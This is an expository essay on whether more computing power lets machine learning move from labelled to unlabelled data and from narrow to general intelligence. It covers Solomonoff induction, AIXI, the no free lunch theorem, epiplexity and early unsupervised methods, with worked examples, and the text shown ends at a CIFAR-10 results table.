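# Whether more computing power leads machine learning from labelled data to unlabelled data, and from narrow to general intelligence

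## The question and the terms it uses

Machine learning is the part of artificial intelligence in which a program works out its behaviour from data, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote for each case. Until the late 2010s, most machine learning systems in everyday use learned from examples that people had labelled with the right answer, and each system did one job, such as recognising faces or transcribing speech. Researchers have long wanted to get past both limits, and some expected to do so mainly through faster and more plentiful computers. They expected that with enough computing power machines could learn from raw, unlabelled data, and that systems which learned this way would become general instead of specialised.

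In *Mark Zuckerberg's Words on AI*, Facebook's founder argued that nobody understood how general learning without labels works, and that until somebody did, no amount of computing power would produce a system that can do everything a person can (Zuckerberg, 2016). He rejected the view, which he attributed to some people, that machines would surpass human intelligence more or less naturally as Moore's law (the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) made computing cheaper.

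Zuckerberg treated the two halves as a single problem, and many researchers did the same, for practical reasons. Labelling data takes people's time. It is impossible to label everything in the world, as Yann LeCun and Ishan Misra put it in Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* (2021), and some tasks, such as translating languages with few written texts, lack enough labelled examples. Each set of labels is also made for one task. Someone who has labelled a million photographs "cow" or "zebra" can use them to train a program to tell the species apart, but would have to label them again to train one to spot lame animals. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), Radford, Wu and colleagues described the systems of their day as "narrow experts" and suspected that training on one task at a time was a major cause. They wanted "competent generalists" that would not need a new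 hand-labelled dataset for every task.

A program can learn from unlabelled data and still be narrow, so success in learning without labels is not by itself evidence of general intelligence. For example, a program that learned to sort unlabelled animal photographs into groups of look-alikes would do only that. O'Reilly's *To supervise or not to supervise in AI?* says that unsupervised learning may be a necessary step from narrow to general AI, but that the bigger job is to build machines flexible enough to solve many unrelated problems, including ones they have never encountered.

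### Four ways to learn from photographs of animals

Suppose a zoo owns a million photographs of its animals and wants a program to learn from them.

In supervised learning, people first label each photograph with the right answer. The program guesses what a picture shows, and the training procedure compares the guess with the label and adjusts the program to reduce the error. Zuckerberg compares this to showing a child a picture book and naming everything in it. Ilya Sutskever, then at Google, explained why it works in an interview with Beyer (2015), in *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*. With a big model and a lot of data, he said, the error on the training examples ends up close to the error on new ones, so reducing the first also reduces the second. But the system can fail on pictures unlike those it was trained on. LeCun and Misra point out that a system trained on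 many photographs of cows might not recognize a cow lying on a beach.

In unsupervised learning, the zoo's photographs come without labels. The program can look for groups of similar pictures, or estimate which arrangements of pixels are likely. Sutskever told Beyer that he could not articulate what one wants from unsupervised learning, and that it had not yet made a profound difference to any important application. He proposed testing it indirectly by showing a system many YouTube videos, then giving it an ordinary labelled task and seeing whether it recognises objects more accurately than it would have without the videos.

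Self-supervised learning trains a program to predict any hidden part of the data from any visible part, so the data supplies the answers and nobody has to write them down. In a photograph, the hidden part can be a square of the image. In text, it can be a word in the middle of a sentence or the next word. LeCun and Misra prefer this name to "unsupervised", which they find misleading, because the method uses far more feedback than supervised learning does. The label "zebra" gives the program one word per photograph to check its guess against, while a covered square of 100 by 100 pixels gives it 10,000 pixels. Introductions such as Holloway's *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning* list only supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning as the main kinds. On that list, self-supervised learning counts as unsupervised because no person labels the data.

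In reinforcement learning, the program acts and receives a score. The zoo might have it write a caption for each photograph and ask the keepers to mark the captions out of ten. Nobody supplies the correct caption, so the program has to learn which captions score well by trying them. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) follows the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto in describing a cycle of observation, action and reward, in which the learner tries to collect as much reward as it can. The score can also come from a source other than a person, such as a game's scoreboard or a test of whether computer code works.

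Working systems mix these methods. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, begin with pretraining, in which they learn by self-supervision to predict a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which post-training then develops using human examples, human preferences or automatic scoring. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, describes reinforcement learning in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. So even if a base model learned without labels, the product that people use may not have.

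### Narrow and general

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could only play chess. It was very strong but very narrow, and any useful definition has to separate strength from breadth. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scheme that does so, called "Levels of AGI" (artificial general intelligence). *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes its two definitions. Performance is the depth of a system's capabilities, or how it compares with people at a given task, and generality is their breadth, or the range of tasks on which it reaches a set standard. A version of the scheme in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) classes Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo as narrow systems that perform at least as well as 99 per cent of skilled adults.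 To count as general, a system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

Two categories, narrow and general, are probably too few. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to treating generality as a yes-or-no property, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out their alternative of five levels, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. The top level covers the whole suite of human cognitive tasks. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI* adds a "broad" category between narrow and general. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) argues that anything with realistic resources probably could not be general without limit, and that even humans are unlikely to have reached the maximum. It also says that one sign of narrowness is that a person has to reprogram or reconfigure the system when the context or task changes slightly.

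Generality, then, comes in degrees, and there are at least three things to measure. For the zoo program, breadth is whether it can also estimate an animal's age, answer visitors' questions and plan the feeding rota. Performance is how well it does each of these compared with a keeper. The ability to learn new tasks is tested when an okapi arrives and the program has to recognise it from three pictures. A system can score high on one measure and low on another. AlphaGo performed well at Go but had almost no breadth, while a chatbot that discusses tax, poetry and otters at an amateur's level has breadth but low performance. The ability to learn new tasks is the most closely tied to labels, because a program that needs ten thousand labelled pictures to recognise an okapi still depends on labelled data, however many species it already knows. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure generality.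 In May 2026 a Google DeepMind paper, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, was still proposing a new taxonomy of the cognitive abilities that a general system should match.

### Neural networks, training and compute

Most recent attempts at either half of the question use neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the total and passes the result to the next layer. The multipliers represent the strengths of the connections between units, in loose imitation of a brain. Training on data determines these strengths, as Collins (2017) explains in a book review, *Pedro Domingos's The Master Algorithm*. The strengths, along with a few similar adjustable numbers, are the network's parameters. GPT-2, the largest of the language models that Radford and colleagues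 trained, has about 1.5 billion parameters.

Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, lists the steps of pretraining. The parameters start at random values. The network takes a stretch of data and predicts each item from the ones before it. A formula turns the quality of the predictions into a single number, the loss, which is lower when the predictions are better. A method called backpropagation then works out, for every parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. Finally each parameter moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

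new value = old value − step size × slope of the loss

If raising a parameter by 0.001 would raise the loss by 0.002, the slope is 2, and with a step size of 0.01 the computer lowers the parameter by 0.02. In this method, called gradient descent, the computer adjusts all the parameters at once, then repeats the process with new batches of data many thousands of times. The arithmetic is the same whether the right answer came from a zookeeper or from a covered square, so moving from labelled to unlabelled data does not by itself require a new training procedure.

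Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are additions or multiplications of numbers with a decimal point. For language models, a common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for every token of training text, a token being a short word or part of one. Two of the six go into making the prediction and four into working out the slopes. A network with one billion parameters that reads 20 billion tokens needs about 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. A chip that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in about two weeks. Ten such chips would need less than a day and a half if the work divided perfectly among them, but the compute would be the same. Better hardware does the same compute faster and more cheaply. A company can also get more compute by spending more on the same chips, so growth in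 compute is not a direct measure of progress in hardware.

### Working out the loss by hand

The usual loss for language models is cross-entropy, also known as log-perplexity, which can be calculated by hand. In the example sentence "Cows eat grass", each word counts as one token. A language model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, but the loss uses only the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Raschka calculates the loss by taking the natural logarithm of each of these probabilities, changing the sign, and averaging. The table below uses invented probabilities for one model, early in its training and again later.

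| Word that came next | Early probability | −ln | Later probability | −ln |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cows (as the first word) | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| eat (after "Cows") | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| grass (after "Cows eat") | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Average (the loss) | | 2.07 | | 1.61 |

Training has reduced the loss from 2.07 to 1.61. Perplexity is the number e raised to the power of the loss, so it falls from 7.9 to 5.0. A perplexity of 5 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among five equally likely words.

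Multiplying the probabilities in a column gives the probability of the whole sentence, which rises from 0.002 to 0.008. This is why a low loss on a body of text is equivalent to a high probability for that text. Greene explains that with logarithms to base 2, each entry becomes the smallest number of bits that could encode the word for someone who has the same model. The sentence takes about 9.0 bits early on and 7.0 later, so a model that predicts text better can also compress it into a smaller file.

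An average loss can hide differences between words. The model in the table became no better at guessing the first word, and all of the gain came from the other two. One confident mistake can also outweigh several good guesses, because if the model gave the actual word a probability of 0.001, that word adds 6.9 to the total before averaging. The average also depends on the text and on how the model splits it into tokens, so a fair comparison needs the same text and the same unit. For this reason, Radford and colleagues divided by a standard unit, such as the character, byte or word. Researchers normally measure the loss on text kept out of training, because a model could otherwise score well by memorising.

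Researchers disagree on how much the loss reveals about intelligence. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues that the many methods of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training one very good predictor, and he wants developers to compare their progress by perplexity. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but says it leaves out whatever reinforcement learning adds afterwards. Raschka notes that loss does not measure success at tasks, though he is fascinated by how well it tracks the models' apparent real-world performance.

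### Three meanings of "hardware alone"

People who argue over whether hardware is enough often have different claims in mind.

On the strictest reading, only the compute grows, and the algorithm and the data stay the same. The zoo keeps its million photographs and its training method, but buys computers that can train a larger network or go through the photographs more times. The network can still learn only what those photographs contain. Researchers can test the claim in this form by training networks of different sizes on identical data and comparing them.

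A looser reading keeps the algorithm fixed and lets compute and data grow together. In 2015 Sutskever already described it as common knowledge that a single problem could be solved by getting a lot of data and training a big neural network. The scaling hypothesis extends this idea to intelligence in general, and from 2020 researchers fitted formulas, called scaling laws, to show how the loss falls as models and datasets grow. Calling this "hardware alone" is a stretch, because the extra data does not come from the chips. Unlabelled data matters a great deal here because a collection of raw text or pictures can sometimes grow a thousandfold along with the computers, while human labelling cannot easily do so.

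The third claim is that more powerful hardware helps researchers find new algorithms or makes old ones worth using. Some sound ideas about neural networks from the 1990s were impractical on the computers of the time and became useful once researchers could run them on graphics processors (GPUs), chips designed for drawing images. Sutskever recalled that his colleague Alex Krizhevsky wrote very fast GPU code when few people knew how, and that it let them train larger networks than anyone before and get much better results. Cheap compute also lets researchers try more ideas and discard bad ones sooner. Supporters of this claim compare computers with aircraft engines, because powered flight had to wait for an engine with enough power for its weight, though someone still had to build and steer the aeroplane.

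On the first two readings, hardware is sufficient, given an existing learning algorithm and, on the looser reading, a supply of data. The engine comparison depends only on the weaker claim that hardware is necessary. Zuckerberg's objection is to the claim that hardware is sufficient. Even if he is right that machine power is useless without an understanding of general learning, cheaper machines could still lead people to that understanding, or to a method that works before anyone understands it.

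The answer differs for chips, data and algorithms, and their effects are hard to separate in the historical record because all three usually changed at once between one famous system and the next. Comparing two such systems shows how much the field progressed, but only an experiment that holds some of these factors fixed can show how much of that progress came from compute.

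## From 1964: what unlimited computing could do in theory

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, an American pioneer of artificial intelligence, published a general method of prediction that needs no labelled data. It would work for photographs, text or share prices, but only on a computer with unlimited speed and memory. It is probably the strongest theoretical support for the view that computing power is enough.

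### Solomonoff's universal predictor

Solomonoff's method treats data as a string of 0s and 1s, as computers do, and predicts the next bit. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) presents it as a combination of the Greek philosopher Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that agrees with the observations and Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest. Solomonoff kept every such theory but gave the simpler ones more weight. He treated a theory as a computer program that prints the data, and counted shorter programs as simpler.

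1. List every possible program for some chosen computer.
2. Give each program a starting weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits, so that a 5-bit program gets 1/32 and a 6-bit program gets 1/64. This is also the chance of producing the program by tossing a coin for each bit.
3. Run all the programs and discard those whose output disagrees with the data so far.
4. Add up the weights of the remaining programs that print 0 next, do the same for 1, and turn the two totals into probabilities.

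Steps 3 and 4 are an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. If x is the data so far, the total weight of the programs that fit is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

and the probability that a 1 comes next is M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1)). The sum leaves out programs that merely add unused bits to the end of a shorter one.

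Suppose the data so far are 010101. The table below gives four programs, with invented lengths.

| Program | Length | Starting weight | Fits 010101? | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print 0 forever | 4 bits | 32/512 | No | |
| Repeat 01 forever | 5 bits | 16/512 | Yes | 0 |
| Print 010101, then 0 forever | 9 bits | 1/512 | Yes | 0 |
| Print 010101, then 1 forever | 9 bits | 1/512 | Yes | 1 |

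The programs that fit have a total weight of 18/512. Those that predict 0 next have a weight of 17/512, so the predictor gives 0 a probability of 17/18, or about 94 per cent. If the next two bits are 0 and 1, only the repeating program is left. A real computer can run infinitely many other programs, including some that repeat 01 a million times and then change, so the prediction would approach certainty without reaching it.

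A string's Kolmogorov complexity, named after the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, is the length of the shortest program that prints the string. A string of a thousand 9s has low complexity because a one-line loop can print it. A program that prints a thousand random digits has to contain the digits, so their complexity is high.

Kolmogorov complexity also limits how much Solomonoff's predictor can get wrong. Solomonoff proved the first such limit 14 years after publishing the theory, according to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*. The simplest version applies to a sequence that some program can generate without randomness. The probabilities that the predictor gives to the wrong bit, added up over infinitely many steps, total at most K × ln 2, where K is the complexity of the whole sequence and ln 2 is about 0.69. For the repeating sequence in the table, K is 5, so the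 total is at most 3.5, and the predictor can give the wrong bit a probability of one half or more at most six times.

The reason is that the predictor never eliminates the shortest correct program. That program has weight 2^(−K), so the predictor gives the whole sequence a probability of at least 2^(−K). The total loss over all steps is therefore at most K × ln 2, and the probability on the wrong bit at each step is at most the loss at that step. If the sequence involves chance, a similar limit applies to the squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities, as long as some program can compute the true ones.

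These guarantees are weaker than they look because the length of a program depends on the computer chosen in step 1. For any string, someone could build a machine on which a one-bit program prints it. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, notes that changing the machine shifts the error limit only by a constant, so the method succeeds in the long run even with a terrible choice. But *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that a sufficiently poor choice can make the limit arbitrarily large, and a guarantee of at most a trillion mistakes is of little use. Rathmanner and Hutter want a "natural" machine with no built-in knowledge of particular strings, though they concede that nobody has a rigorous definition of natural. So even the universal predictor has an inductive bias (a built-in preference for some explanations over others), because it favours those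 that are short on the chosen machine.

No computer can carry out the method exactly. The list of programs is infinite, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that has printed nothing for a while will eventually print another bit. A computer can only approximate M(x) from below, by running more programs for longer and adding the weight of each one that prints x. More compute never makes this estimate worse, but nobody can tell how close it is to the true value.

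### From prediction to action

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, asked what unlimited computing would make easy. Perfect chess would become trivial, because the machine could check every line of play. Driving a car would not, because it is a challenge in itself to define the problem precisely. Hutter's proposal, AIXI, is a reinforcement learner, so its definition of success comes from outside, as a reward. In each cycle of action and reward it considers every program q that could be producing what it has observed so far, weights these programs as Solomonoff did, and follows the policy (the rule for choosing actions) with the highest value of

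Σ 2^(−length of q) × total future reward from following the policy if q is the real world.

Hutter argues that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. Somebody has to supply its rewards, so it does not learn from raw data alone. It is uncomputable for the same reasons as Solomonoff's predictor.

Hutter therefore designed a version that a computer could run in principle, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle. Before it starts, AIXItl checks every string of a set length for valid proofs that some program never overestimates its future reward. It keeps the programs that have such a proof and are short enough. In each cycle it runs all of them, and each outputs an action and an estimate of future reward. If a program runs out of time, its estimate is set to zero. AIXItl then takes the action with the highest estimate. Hutter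 proved that, judged by these estimates, AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the limits that has such a proof, including any intelligent one.

The computing time per cycle is of the order of t × 2^l. For programs of 100 bits, about as much information as a dozen characters of text, 2^l is about 10³⁰. A chip that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 400 million years for one cycle, even if each program took a single step. The proof search that comes first would take far longer. Every extra bit doubles the time, so if computers doubled in speed every two years, the search could cover programs one bit longer with each doubling.

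In principle, then, unlimited computing is enough for prediction, and for action once someone supplies a reward. But brute force is impractical, even with exponential growth in hardware. Hutter fairly described the achievement as reducing the problem of AI to computational questions, but those questions turned out to be most of the problem. A practical learner can search only a tiny fraction of the possible programs, and its designers have to decide which ones.

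### The no free lunch theorem

A theorem that David Wolpert proved in 1996 seems to imply that no such decision can be right in general. It shows that, averaged over every possible problem in which a learner must give each example one of two labels, every learner is 50 per cent accurate on examples it has not seen.

The smallest interesting case has two new photographs, each showing either a cow or a zebra. Two programs have trained on the same labelled photographs. One guesses that both new photographs show zebras, and the other guesses that the first shows a zebra and the second a cow.

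| True answer | Accuracy of "zebra, zebra" | Accuracy of "zebra, cow" |
|---|---|---|
| zebra, zebra | 100% | 50% |
| zebra, cow | 50% | 100% |
| cow, zebra | 50% | 0% |
| cow, cow | 0% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

The same happens with any other guesses and any number of photographs. Neither training nor a faster computer makes a difference, because among the problems that agree with the old photographs, every labelling of the new ones occurs equally often. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) describes a statistician who begins by treating all k^n functions from n inputs to k outputs as equally probable. The statistician then learns nothing from the data about inputs not yet seen. Solomonoff's predictor would also average 50 per cent on the photograph test.

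Researchers have often cited the no free lunch theorem as evidence that each kind of problem needs its own learner, which would rule out a general one. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, reply that the theorem averages performance over problems that are mostly unlike real ones. It treats all labelings as equally likely, so a 0 is as likely as a 1 even after a million 1s in a row.

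Their argument relies on compression. Almost all random strings are incompressible. Fewer than two in a million can be shortened by 20 bits or more, whatever their length, because there are too few short programs. Real data are far more compressible. With an ordinary compression program, Goldblum and colleagues reduced a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, including the software needed to unpack it. The same data shuffled at random came to 837 megabytes. For a collection of recorded speech, the figures were 8.4 and 9.7 gigabytes. If every possible dataset were equally likely, the chance of drawing one as compressible as the reviews would be less than one in 10 to the power of a billion.

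### Do neural networks prefer simple answers?

A learner that prefers simple answers could therefore do well on many real problems, and Goldblum and colleagues argue that neural networks are such learners. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, and turned each row into a small picture with one pixel for each column. They then trained a convolutional network, a type designed for images, which looks for the same local patterns all over a picture. The position of a pixel meant nothing, so these pictures had no such patterns, but the network still classified new rows well.

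To find out why, they compressed the trained networks and used a formula that limits how much worse a network can do on new data:

error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here K is the length of the compressed network in bits, n is the number of training examples, and δ is the chance that the limit fails. If a network trained on 100,000 examples compresses to 1,000 bits, then with 95 per cent confidence its error rate on new examples is at most 6 percentage points higher than on the training examples. For the tables, the limits came close to the networks' actual errors, so the networks' simplicity accounts for most of their success.

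Another test used GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short arithmetic expressions, so that they knew how complex each sequence was. For example, (2 + i) × i gives a sequence that starts 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability GPT-3 gave to a sequence fell exponentially as the sequence's complexity rose, roughly as in Solomonoff's weighting, and the largest version of GPT-3 favoured simple sequences more than much smaller versions did. But GPT-3 was trained on a huge amount of human text, and could have learned the preference from it.

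They therefore tried GPT-2 models with random parameters and no training, this time on strings of bits. These models also produced simple, repetitive strings more often than chance would, but the effect was tiny. For strings of 100 bits, the average complexity was 98.0, against 98.4 for uniformly random strings, while trained GPT-2 models averaged between 46 and 61. The difference between untrained models and chance is statistically clear, but nearly all of the trained models' preference for simplicity came from training on text. The experiment with tables is better evidence that a network's bias can be useful on an unfamiliar subject.

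Goldblum and colleagues also showed that one learner can replace two specialised ones. They combined a small image network, GoogLeNet, with a large one, ViT, and added a penalty for relying on the large one. The combination matched the better network on two datasets. On the small CIFAR-10, it scored 93.9 per cent, compared with 93.8 for GoogLeNet alone and 72.0 for ViT. On the much larger ImageNet, it scored 81.1 per cent, the same as ViT, while GoogLeNet scored 69.8. On CIFAR-100, another small dataset, it scored 72.0 per cent, below GoogLeNet's 75.2.

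*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) objects to simplicity as the explanation, arguing that complexity depends on the chosen language and that no known theorem links the complexity of an individual model to how well it generalises. The error formula above does not settle the matter, because it works for any ranking of the possible networks fixed in advance, and ranking them by length is useful only if short ones happen to fit the data. It is also unclear how ordinary training would find short programs. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that the common practice of keeping a network's parameters small already acts as a strong preference for algorithmic simplicity.

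The reply to Wolpert succeeds without fully explaining why real problems share structure, because it needs only the fact that they do. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove this fact mathematically. Shared structure makes a general learner possible, but the learner's success depends on its bias matching the world, and compute alone does not create that match.

### Causes that unlabelled data cannot reveal

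Many researchers hoped that a program could discover the separate causes behind unlabelled pictures, such as an animal's size and the brightness of the light, and store each as its own number. They call this disentanglement. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this is impossible without inductive biases in both the learner and the data.

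A case with two causes shows why. Let size s and brightness b vary independently, each following a bell curve with an average of 0 and a spread of 1. Now define two other quantities:

u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (s − b)/√2

These also vary independently and follow exactly the same bell curves, and anyone who knows u and v can work out s and b. A photograph with s = 1 and b = 1 has u = 1.41 and v = 0. The basic causes of the photographs could therefore be s and b or u and v, and both pairs produce the same photographs equally often. If s and b are the true causes, a program that uses u and v has mixed them up, because a change in size alone alters both of its numbers. No number of photographs and no computer can expose the mistake. Locatello and colleagues proved that two or more independent causes with a smooth spread of values always have infinitely many such alternatives.

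They also tested whether existing methods avoid the problem in practice, training more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets whose true causes were known. A training run's settings and random starting point seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and there was no apparent way to pick out the good models without labels. Models that separated the causes better did not seem to need fewer labelled examples to learn later tasks.

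The theorem concerns recovering true causes, which prediction does not require, so it does not show that learning without labels fails. The two accounts give every photograph the same probability, so they have the same loss, and a program that uses the wrong one predicts new photographs just as well. The difference matters when somebody intervenes, for example by dimming the lights while the animals stay the same size. Locatello and colleagues add that the real world may have structure that a program with a well-chosen bias can use. Solomonoff's predictor would put more weight on the account with the shorter program, which is a reasonable guess but could be wrong.

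### What more compute extracts from the same data

Solomonoff's theory takes into account a program's length but not how long it takes to run. In Hutter's example, a short program can decode an encrypted message using its public key, so AIXI would need very little data to learn how. But the program has to find the prime factors of a huge number, which can take longer than anyone can wait. Current language models have an even tighter limit. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers, the networks behind these models, do a bounded amount of computation on each input and so cannot carry out many simple but slow procedures.

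Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, built a theory for learners with a limited budget. Consider only the programs P that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time T, and choose the one that minimises

length of P + average of log₂(1/P(X))

The length of the winning program, in bits, is the data's epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity"). It measures how much structure a learner with that budget can extract, and the other term measures how much still looks random to that learner. For example, the output of a pseudorandom number generator has low Kolmogorov complexity because the generator is a short program. But a learner without the time to work out the generator sees only noise and can learn almost nothing from it.

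Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their rough estimate is the area between the loss curve and its final level. On pure noise the loss never falls, and on a trivial pattern it drops at once and then stays flat, so both give a small area. A large area means the network kept learning structure for a long time.

They demonstrated this with a row of 64 cells, each either 0 or 1, which a fixed rule updated 48 times. Each cell's new value depended only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. A network had to predict the final row from the first. Under rule 15, it soon predicted perfectly. Under rule 30, it made no progress. Under rule 54, it kept improving with more compute and learned far more structure than under the other two. All three rules are about equally short to write down, so the length of the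 generating program cannot explain the difference.

With more compute, a learner can usually get more out of the same data. Finzi and colleagues derive this from assumptions about neural network training, chiefly that larger networks learn more from each example and that increasing only network size or only data brings diminishing returns. As compute increases, epiplexity typically grows and the data's apparent randomness shrinks.

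There are exceptions. In another experiment with rule 54, networks that went straight to predicting the final row learned increasingly elaborate regularities as compute rose, probably by recognising moving patterns and what happens when they collide. Above a certain amount of compute, a network that worked through the intermediate rows did better, and epiplexity fell abruptly. That network had probably found the short rule itself and was applying it repeatedly. Finzi and colleagues expect this to be uncommon with natural data, where the equivalent would be something like simulating the laws of physics.

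The kind of data also matters. With the same compute, ordinary web text yielded the most structure, followed by chess games and then small images. More than 99 per cent of the information in the images, such as exact pixel values, was effectively random. The order of the data can also matter. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games written with the final position either after the moves or before them. Putting the position first made prediction harder and left a higher loss, but the network learned more structure. After further training, it was much better than the other network at judging which side was ahead, and equally good at chess puzzles. So a lower loss does not always mean more reusable knowledge, although they stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee success on any particular new task. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*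 (2026) already uses the measure to select and generate training data.

A fixed dataset also limits how much structure a learner can extract, even with unlimited compute. Extra compute brings the learner closer to this limit, but only more data can raise it. When the loss follows the usual scaling laws, the limit is proportional to D^(1−β), where D is the size of the dataset in tokens and β describes how quickly the loss falls as data are added. If β were 0.3, ten times as much data would raise the limit about fivefold.

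## From 2006: the first attempts to learn without labels on large hardware

Solomonoff's predictor showed that learning without labels is possible in principle. In practice, the most promising learners in the early 2000s were neural networks with many layers, but researchers struggled to train them. A deep network can build features in stages, such as edges in one layer, eyes and ears in the next, and then whole faces. But with small random starting values, the slopes that backpropagation computed for the early layers were so close to zero that those layers hardly changed, and with large ones, training usually settled on a poor solution.

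### Training one layer at a time

Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, found good starting values by training the layers separately, from the bottom up. They treated each pair of neighbouring layers as a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small network that learns which features tend to occur in its input. In the bottom pair, the lower layer holds the pixels of an image and the upper layer holds feature detectors, each of which is either on or off. Training has four steps:

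1. Put an image into the lower layer. Each detector switches on with a probability that depends on the pixels and on the strengths of its connections to them.
2. Run the connections backwards, so that the active detectors produce a reconstruction of the image, and then work out which detectors the reconstruction would switch on.
3. Compare the two passes and adjust every connection.
4. After many images, freeze the layer, use the outputs of its detectors as the data for the next layer, and start again.

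The adjustment in step 3 is

change in strength = step size × (how often pixel and detector are both on with real images − how often both are on with reconstructions)

If a pixel and a detector are both on for 60 per cent of real images but only 50 per cent of reconstructions, the rule strengthens their connection by 0.01 when the step size is 0.1. The rule uses no labels, so researchers called this stage unsupervised pretraining. They usually followed it with fine-tuning, which used labelled examples to adjust the whole network.

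Hinton and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Their network had about 1.7 million connections, and they added the labels when they trained the top layer. Training one layer at a time took a few hours per layer on one ordinary processor and gave an error rate of 2.49 per cent. They then trained all the layers together, which reduced the error rate to 1.25 per cent and brought the total training time to about a week. Among ordinary networks trained with labels from the start and not designed specifically for images, the best had an error rate of about 1.5 per cent. Networks designed to use the geometry of images still did better than the new method, at 0.95 per cent.

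The result drew attention because it showed that deep networks could work, and because of the argument behind it. The label of a digit carries at most log₂(10), or about 3.3, bits of information, while the image has 784 pixels. Hinton and colleagues pointed out that a model that must account for the image can therefore learn many more parameters without merely memorising its examples. The advance came from a method and needed very little hardware, but the researchers suspected that matching human recognition of shapes would take much bigger networks than theirs, which had about as many parameters as 0.002 cubic millimetres of mouse brain.

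### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its own input. Its first half, the encoder, might turn the 784 pixels of a digit into 30 numbers, called the code, and its second half, the decoder, turns the code back into 784 pixels. The loss is the squared difference between the original and the reconstruction, summed over the pixels, so the picture itself serves as the right answer. Thirty numbers cannot record every pixel separately, so the network has to use regularities, such as the continuity of pen strokes. After training, a researcher can discard the decoder and use the code as a description of the picture for another task, such as naming the digit from a few labelled examples.

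Researchers had expected since the 1980s that deep autoencoders would work well, given fast enough computers, enough data, and starting values close to a good solution. By 2006 they had the computers and the data, and layer-by-layer training supplied the starting values. Without good starting values, a very deep autoencoder could end up producing the average of its training pictures for every input.

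A code can also be larger than the input if the loss penalizes using many features at once. Such a sparse autoencoder represents each picture with a few active features out of a large set. Google later scaled up a network of this type.

### Many simple features

Over the next few years researchers invented increasingly elaborate algorithms for learning features from unlabelled images. Coates, Lee and Ng (2011), in *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, compared several of them with K-means clustering, one of the simplest methods in statistics. They cut random patches of 6 by 6 pixels out of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, then evened out the brightness and reduced the correlations between pixels. They used K-means to find 1,600 typical patches by repeatedly assigning each patch to the nearest typical one and moving each typical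 patch to the average of its group.

Each typical patch served as one feature. The simplest way to describe a new patch is to mark the nearest typical patch with a 1 and all the others with a 0. Coates, Lee and Ng also tried a graded version:

feature k = average distance to all typical patches − distance to typical patch k, or 0 if that is negative

If there were only three typical patches, at distances of 2, 5 and 8, the average distance would be 5 and the features would be 3, 0 and 0. They computed these features across each picture, added them up within each quarter, and used labelled examples to train a simple classifier on the totals.

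| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 37.3% |
| K-means, nearest patch only, 1,600 features | 68.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder, one layer, 1,600 features | 73.4% |
| K-means, graded, 1,600 features | 77.9% |
| Two-layer convolutional deep belief network (an earlier result) | 78.9% |
| K-means, graded, 4,000 features | 79.6% |

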